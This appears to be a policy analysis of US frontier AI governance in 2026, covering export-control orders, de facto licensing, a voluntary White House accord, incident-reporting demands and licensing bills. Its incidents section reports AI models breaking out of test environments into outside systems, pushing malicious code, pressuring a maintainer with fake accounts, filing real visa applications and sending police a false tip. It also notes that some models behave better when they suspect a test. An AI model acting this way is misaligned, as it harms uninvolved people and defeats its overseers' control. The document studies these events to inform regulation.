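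CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) says Altman had dealt with Lutnick and Bessent and described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth".

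The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited Executive Order 14409, although the order's disclaimer says only that section 3 does not authorize licensing.

The denial is right about the law, since nothing obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Fortune, and it had made clear that it did not want a staggered launch. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic also received a request first, and Commerce sent the letter after Anthropic refused. Anthropic then lost its best product for 18 days. OpenAI had seen this happen, so the request it received carried more weight, and it agreed.

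The treatment of OpenAI also weakens the suspicion that the June order was mainly revenge against Anthropic. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and had a much better relationship with the administration than Anthropic did, yet officials slowed its model too, so they apparently were worried about hacking. A grudge may still have affected how harshly they treated Anthropic once it refused.

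In July officials reportedly extended their control to early access. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which organizations could use new models at launch. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources said officials were dictating the access lists.

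Delays are expensive for developers because, as Ball explained in late June, a company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He added that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was warning that the country was deviating from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Several investors and executives told Axios that they could accept rules but not case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

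The government also had too few people to make such decisions well. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Ball said CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the June crisis, although Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, and an unnamed source told Axios that CAISI tested GPT-5.6. Even a capable tester provides little assurance that decisions follow the evidence if officials can sideline it during an emergency.

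### The August framework

The June order had given agencies until August 1 to set up a regular process. On August 4 Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share the details only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

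Officials did not explain the secrecy. They had a good reason to hide the test questions but not the procedure, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review can take, who makes the final decision, or how a company can contest a finding.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that day that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company in the program could still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had published some of the best evidence about these models.

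### How close this came to a license

The Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 request had different strengths when compared with the parts of an ordinary license.

| Part of a license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered activity | Giving foreign nationals access to two named models | General release of three models |
| Ban until approval | Yes, under export law | None in law, but OpenAI waited |
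| Standard | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, with no published test | None published |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Unclear; two White House offices made the request and two cabinet secretaries held talks |
| Burden of proof | On Anthropic in practice | On OpenAI in practice |
| Penalty | Fines and prison under export law | None stated, but Anthropic's case was a warning |
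| Appeal | A lawsuit with uncertain prospects | None |

The quoted standard comes from Lutnick's letter, as reported in The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*. It identifies what officials feared but gives a developer no way to know when a model is safe enough. With no defined test to prepare for, Anthropic had to negotiate until Lutnick was satisfied.

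The burden of proof most resembled that of a licensing system. Anthropic thought that the jailbreak was trivial and that the government had not shown otherwise, but its models stayed off until it had built new safeguards and officials had accepted them. Rasser's proposal would shift the burden to the government, which would have to justify any restriction with an independently checked finding. An emergency order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Rasser also wants a mandatory 30-day review before release. If a model could go on sale after the 30 days unless the government proved a danger, his system would be closer to merger notification than to licensing.

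Ball called the arrangement licensing before most people did. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary order had produced "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint is that nobody knew the requirements. Even the administration could not say what would make it comfortable with a wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were repurposing old powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

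Conner, who supports stronger regulation than Ball does, reached much the same conclusion in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to a license, but argues that the steps work together because, once Commerce had punished one company, the next request did not need a legal threat. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

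Conner worries that a president could abuse the power in secret. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. Conner does not claim that any of this had happened. He proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

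The practice meets the definition of de facto licensing, at least for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release the model and had no legal duty to wait, but it waited until officials were satisfied. The evidence for an industry-wide regime is thinner, because there are only two clear cases, both in June. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but showing officials a model is only voluntary testing unless the company also waits for their answer.

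### What the national-security framing supplied

Treating AI as a national-security matter let the government move quickly. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale and about a day after officials learned of the jailbreak. By contrast, Congress took more than eight months to pass the 1938 drug law after people began dying. Officials in 2026 were able to act before anyone was harmed because the export statute already let them respond to a risk.

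The national-security framing also suited an administration that had promised not to regulate AI. Officials could restrict a product and keep their reasons private while insisting that they had created no new rules. Steve Bannon's followers and national-security conservatives could support these restrictions more easily than an AI agency modeled on the FDA.

These powers covered only part of the problem. An export order does not restrict what a company's American staff do with a model in-house or require anyone to get permission before training one. It is also weak against models with public weights. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer that published its weights before receiving an order would have a strong defense, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

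The national-security powers came without a public standard or a quick appeal, both of which the aircraft law of 1958 had combined with emergency powers. They also didn't provide stability, since Anthropic's model went from legal to banned to legal again within three weeks without any change in the published law. R Street fears the precedent will outlast the dispute, because any later administration can send a similar letter to any developer it dislikes.

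Some of the affected companies therefore had more reason to want a statute. The history of atomic energy suggests that an industry may accept licensing when the alternative is worse. Anthropic's statement on the night of June 12 said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power earlier in June, before the order. OpenAI asked only for "a repeatable process for future model releases", which an agency could provide without a new law.

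The administration, however, had incentives not to seek a statute. It had already obtained delays, tests and changes to both companies' safeguards without asking Congress. A statute would have given officials firmer legal authority, but it would also have required them to publish their standards and defend their decisions in court.

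## July to December 2026: AI incidents bring emergency bills and a voluntary accord

In June 2026 officials worried that people would use new AI models to break into computer systems. From July, developers disclosed that their own models had broken into the systems of organizations they were not meant to attack during tests. Members of Congress proposed bills to shut down or block dangerous models. President Trump signed an accord in which six companies promised to police themselves, and his new AI task force then told all developers to report such incidents.

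### What the models did

The first case to reach Congress involved OpenAI. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on July 23 on a new House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill was unveiled after what the report called an "unprecedented" hack by a rogue model. The victim was probably Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face was reportable under European law, though similar ones in future may not be. The White House's approach was still voluntary at the time.

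More disclosures followed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

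In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so confusion about what was real does not fully explain its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

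Two other cases involved American officials directly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

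| Case | Who or what it affected | Who disclosed it | Official response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI hack | Probably Hugging Face | OpenAI | House bill by July 23 |
| Four Anthropic break-ins | Outside organizations; a public software repository received a malicious package | Anthropic, July 30 to September 9 | White House accord, two months after the first disclosure |
| Meta break-in | One company | Meta, August | The same accord, about eight weeks later |
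| Google break-ins | Three companies | Google, September | The same accord, within the month |
| British test, July | A software project and its maintainer; no resulting harm | AI Security Institute | The institute published an investigation in October |
| Visa applications, May and August | State Department website; officials processed none of them | Anthropic, October 8 | White House task force statement the next day |
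| False murder tip, July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, early October | The same statement, within days |

In the October cases, most of the delay occurred inside Anthropic, and officials reacted quickly once they knew. Anthropic's model filed the first visa application in May, but the company did not discover the problem until late September. The company also took about two months to detect the police tip, and the police complained about the delay. A law requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them would have shortened the delay by perhaps two weeks in either case, while better monitoring could have shortened it by months.

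None of these incidents caused any known deaths. The victims had to investigate and clean up, but most were organizations the public had little reason to think about.

### Congress in September

The incidents reached Congress at the same time as warnings from inside the industry. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could endanger human survival. On September 12, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slowdown in AI development, and Elon Musk backed them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

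Several proposals would require a way to turn models off. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill that would make companies build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar measure for September 16. These proposals are closer to recall orders than to licenses, because a developer could still build and release any model without asking permission. A switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and Anthropic did not notice the visa applications for months. Also, nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public.

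Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a milder bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, in September 2025. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that after the incidents they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it. They wrote in their letter that swarms of rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

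Their bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet and does not require the department's approval, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might propose a license.

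Another Senate proposal had more powerful sponsors. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have.

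Whether this would be licensing depends on the burden of proof. It would be a license if the developer had to wait until officials were satisfied that a model was safe, but if the developer could release the model unless officials showed that it was unsafe, the system would resemble premerger notification with a faster way to block a release. The right to go to court doesn't determine whether the system is licensing, because licensing systems usually allow appeals too.

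| Proposal in September 2026 | Main requirement | Is it licensing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House kill-switch proposals | Developers must build in a switch, or the government can shut down or restrict a risky model | No, mainly shutdown |
| Kennedy's planned bill | Developers must build in a shutdown mechanism | No, shutdown only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must join a federal testing program before deploying the largest models | Partly; it bans release without testing but has no standard to pass |
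| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Developers have a duty of care, and the government can block unsafe models | Possibly, depending on who must prove what |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | Nobody may build superintelligence | No, a ban with no route to approval |

Twenty advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16 about the bill the leaders were drafting. The signers of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and said the government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards. They asked for mandatory independent evaluations, with more examination of models both before companies use them internally and before release. They never mentioned licensing, but such standards and evaluations are two of its main parts. They also wanted states to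 remain free to set stricter rules, which put them at odds with the Thune draft.

None of this came to a vote that month. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". The Associated Press asked members of both parties, and none expected a bill to move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

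### The accord of September 29

Two weeks after dismissing the danger, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," his new name for it.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

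1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
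4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the auditor tells the company's own board, and nothing in the four commitments stops the company from releasing the model anyway.

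The structure resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, outside auditors and a board committee. But in accounting, federal law requires much of this, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false reports.

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on December 3. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce how they planned to put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

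Under this timetable, companies hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the companies write the standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed a deadline would face no stated penalty, although it might be wary of displeasing the administration after the export order against Anthropic in June.

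### The October demand for incident reports

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A few days later Anthropic told the government about the visa applications.

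The SI Force responded on October 9 that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "a critical national security obligation" that was "not optional". The requirement applied to every AI company, including those that had not signed the accord. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

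The statement cites no statute or regulation as the source of this obligation. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but a voluntary promise by six companies cannot create a legal duty for the rest. It also sets no deadline in days and no penalty. Under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, officials could not fine a company merely for ignoring the statement, so the requirement is not legally binding. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) still calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms, and companies had good reason to comply.

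The next steps were also voluntary. In mid-October the SI Force asked Emil Michael, who had argued the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic, to design a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that these define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions, without instructions, that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving are generally classified separately. The agencies also ask companies to report near misses, and recommend that they keep tamper-resistant logs and find the cause of a failure before restarting a system.

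These definitions could be useful whether or not Congress acts. Without them, one company might report every blocked attempt to reach the internet while another might report only successful break-ins. Officials could not then tell which company had the bigger problem.

Companies may still hesitate to report candidly because, as Hoefer notes, an honest account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In November the Justice Department formed a group to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main link to the SI Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A company might reasonably worry that its reports would reach that group. Aviation law dealt with a similar problem in 1958 by leaving accident investigation to a body separate from the agency that issued certificates.

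By mid-November the administration seemed to be encouraging incident reporting rather than demanding it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software company's news page, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that reported serious incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a November 12 discussion about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The accounts differ on who would report. If Emergent is right, officials moved to offer liability protection about five weeks after demanding reports.

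### Whether a major incident brings licensing

De facto licensing came in June 2026, when officials were worried about what people might do with the models. The incidents started to become public in July, and by December they had helped produce a voluntary accord, an unenforceable reporting demand and several bills, but no statute. This sequence does not support the simple claim that a major incident brings licensing.

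The incidents affected Congress. The July kill-switch bill was a direct response to the OpenAI hack, and Hawley and Blumenthal used the later cases to argue for a vote. The incidents' contribution to the alarm in September is harder to judge, because the employees' warnings came at the same time. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after those warnings, and says they renewed interest in older proposals. The advocates' letter cites both the incidents and the warnings. Without the warnings, the incidents might have led to only a few bills.

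Someone who believes in the incident trigger could reply that these incidents were too small. Warner's remark implies that, for many members, the "holy heck moment" had not yet come. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because after each incident that doesn't lead to action, anyone can say the next one will be big enough. By Birkland's two-year standard, Congress also has until the summer of 2028 to act.

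The older licensing laws tended to follow when officials could point to something dangerous but legal that a license would stop, which suggests that this was also missing in 2026. Breaking into computers is already a crime, but prosecutors generally have to prove intent, so a developer whose model broke in by accident may have broken no criminal law. The law on possessing pathogens had a similar gap before 2002.

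However, a license for releasing models would not have closed this gap. The break-ins happened while developers or government evaluators were testing models, and developers normally have to test a model before applying for permission to release it. The incidents better support licensing the developer, or setting rules on how companies contain models during tests. None of the kill-switch proposals would do either, and the Hawley–Blumenthal ban applies only to deployment.

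The AI industry was more open to regulation than industries usually are. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this. Similar willingness had helped to produce licenses in 1926 and 1954. In 2026, however, the executives had asked to slow down, which did not commit them to any particular license, and the president and the Speaker, who controlled the agenda, opposed a law. Bills and public alarm were not enough to overcome that opposition.

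### A step toward licensing or a substitute for it

The accord could make licensing easier to pass later. Its text says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. By then the companies should have auditors who know how to examine AI controls, and Congress could make the audits compulsory and forbid release until a model passes. This would follow the gradual path from notice to approval described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Some of the newest bills already fit this path. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent organizations to check models, much as the accord relies on outside auditors.

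The administration apparently intended the accord to replace regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the accord's unveiling. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organization to write safety and security standards. Voluntary safeguards had already made a law seem less urgent in 2025, as the gene-splicing guidelines had in the 1970s.

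Even an industry body could eventually become a licensing system. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private organization. Stockbrokers who deal with the public must register with FINRA, which can expel those who break its rules. It has this power because federal law requires brokerage firms to join. An AI standards body with optional membership could not keep a developer out of the market, but Congress could later make membership compulsory.

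Events up to early December better fit the reading that the accord was a substitute for legislation. Officials put their effort into dates and auditors, while the Senate draft seems to have made little progress and was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on December 4. The accord may not be the reason, since Congress had been away for the election and the negotiators still had basic disagreements. Two weeks before the accord, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it". His MONITOR Act later proposed a license.

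A company delaying a model because of a bad audit would show that the accord is turning into something stronger. So would auditors reporting to the government as well as to the board. The administration's secrecy makes that reporting less likely to help Congress, which cannot easily copy a system it hasn't seen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that lawmakers need to see the government's process for reviewing models to write guardrails into law.

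### What a deadlier incident might change

An AI incident that killed people would give Congress the reason to act that it lacked in September. Johnson could hardly send the House home for six weeks if a rogue model had just shut down a hospital and patients had died. Solender observes that Congress is most likely to cooperate across parties after a crisis, citing the 2022 gun safety law as one example. That law also shows that a law passed quickly after deaths need not be strict. Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and it tightened background checks on buyers under 21 but did not require a license to own a gun.

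The content of an AI law would probably depend on which bill was closest to ready. In September 2026 the easiest bill to pass might have been one requiring a kill switch, a measure that is simple to explain and lets developers release models as before. By December there was also a full licensing bill. A disaster in 2027 could therefore lead to a stricter law than the same disaster would have in the summer of 2026, even if the public were no angrier.

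The right remedy would also depend on how the people died:

- If a model escaped from a developer's test, the useful rules would cover containment and monitoring before release.
- If a criminal used a model that was on sale, a license for release or for access might have prevented it.
- If the attacker used a foreign model with public weights, an American license would have made little difference.

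The third possibility is plausible. Emergent reports that Bessent blamed Chinese AI models for a cyberattack in France that hit refrigeration systems and a blood bank. If people had died in a similar attack on an American blood bank, Congress might well have passed a licensing requirement for American developers, because that was the bill it had. The 1962 drug law that followed thalidomide was also a poor match for the disaster that prompted it.

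A hurried law could also do damage. A remote kill switch would attract hackers, and turning off a model that hospitals and power companies rely on could hurt people. Frightened legislators might accept a sweeping override of state laws in return for a weak federal standard, as the advocates feared in September. Schiff worries that regulation could lock in monopolies, which seems more likely if only the largest companies have draft text ready when Congress needs it.

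Congress would be more tempted to impose harsh penalties after deaths, especially if a company had known about the problem and kept quiet. But most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from the developers themselves. If Congress punished companies for what they disclosed, without giving investigators another way to learn about failures, it might find out less about the next one. A law could avoid this by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, but legislators would find that distinction easier to defend before anyone had died.

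## November and December 2026: licensing bills in Congress and what stands in their way

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would let officials block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ over who tests a model and what happens when the results are inconclusive. Only one had a Republican sponsor, and no such bill can pass the Senate without Republican votes.

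### The three proposals

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They followed it with a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act the same day as the SAFE outline.

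Hashim and colleagues find that the three bills share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block the dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage in early December | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft in the House | House proposal, summary published November 19 |
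| Lead sponsors | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Trahan (D) |
| What a developer needs before release | The government's approval | A model that meets federal safety standards | No approval and no binding federal standard |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
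| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Only the MONITOR Act is clearly a licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would work like a license if developers needed confirmation that a model met the federal standards before releasing it. The Commerce Secretary's separate power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous differs from a license because it would have no effect unless officials used it. The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to merger notification, since a release would go ahead unless the government stepped in.

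The SAFE draft is the most ambitious of the three in other respects. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so if a model broke into a company's systems without being told to, the company could presumably recover its costs. CAISI could also require developers to keep a specified level of human oversight and to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which an ordinary license doesn't control. Hashim and colleagues read these provisions as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

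In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties, due process for developers and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

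### One release under each bill

Suppose all the rules of each bill are in force and a company finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It wants its engineers to use the model from March and its customers to have it in May. In April a tester gets past the safeguards several times. The company considers the results trivial, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but the tester disagrees, and nobody can settle the question by May.

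Under the MONITOR Act, an independent organization would have examined the model, but the company would need the government's approval to release it. A regulator who was still unsure in May could withhold that approval. The approval rule applies to release, so it would not by itself have stopped the engineers from using the model since March.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have tested the model before the engineers got it, and might have found the weakness then. The result in May would depend on how officials had written the safety standard. If it required developers to show that their safeguards resist attack, doubt about those safeguards would be enough to keep the model off the market. If it banned only models with a proven dangerous ability, the company might meet the standard, and the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether to block the release anyway.

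Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the company could probably start selling in May. The testers' report would alert officials, but the model would not have to meet any binding federal standard, so the government would have to conclude that the model was dangerous and act in time.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other rules would start 18 months later. Models could become much more capable in that time. Eighteen months before December 2026, Claude Opus 4 had been out for two weeks, and no model had yet taken over the British testers' simulated company network.

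None of the three bills would obviously have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing. The SAFE draft comes closest, because its evaluators would already be inside the company, but they would also need rules for containing models during tests.

### From the Great American AI Act to the revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan's bill began as a compromise with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to join him. On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on reviewing new models, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

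The draft would require developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report on new models, notify CAISI of critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Independent verification organizations licensed by CAISI would audit the large developers, but the developers themselves would need no license. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan plan, explains that a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that an auditor found too dangerous.

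The definition of a "critical safety incident" was usefully broader than those in state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident did not have to involve actual harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists children's safety, discrimination and payment for copyrighted work among the subjects left out.

In return for these duties, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Such preemption had already failed twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That winter, Republicans left a similar block out of the defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Trump, who had said the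 country "MUST have one Federal Standard", then issued an executive order seeking a national policy. Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption still needs a bipartisan deal in Congress.

The June draft was meant to be that deal, but groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

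After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, the first FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Its duties grew with the size of the developer, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

- Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) had to publish reports on its models and report incidents.
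- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to register, publish a safety plan and pass a yearly independent audit.
- A "very large" developer, for which the corresponding figures were $5 billion and $10 billion, also had to keep a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment. Roughly five companies were that big.

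Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and state attorneys general could help enforce the law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a release carried by Capitol Releases. But it was mainly a reporting and auditing bill.

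The July bill narrowed preemption to transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the same areas the leading states had regulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the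 three laws around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, and none of them requires developers to get approval before release.

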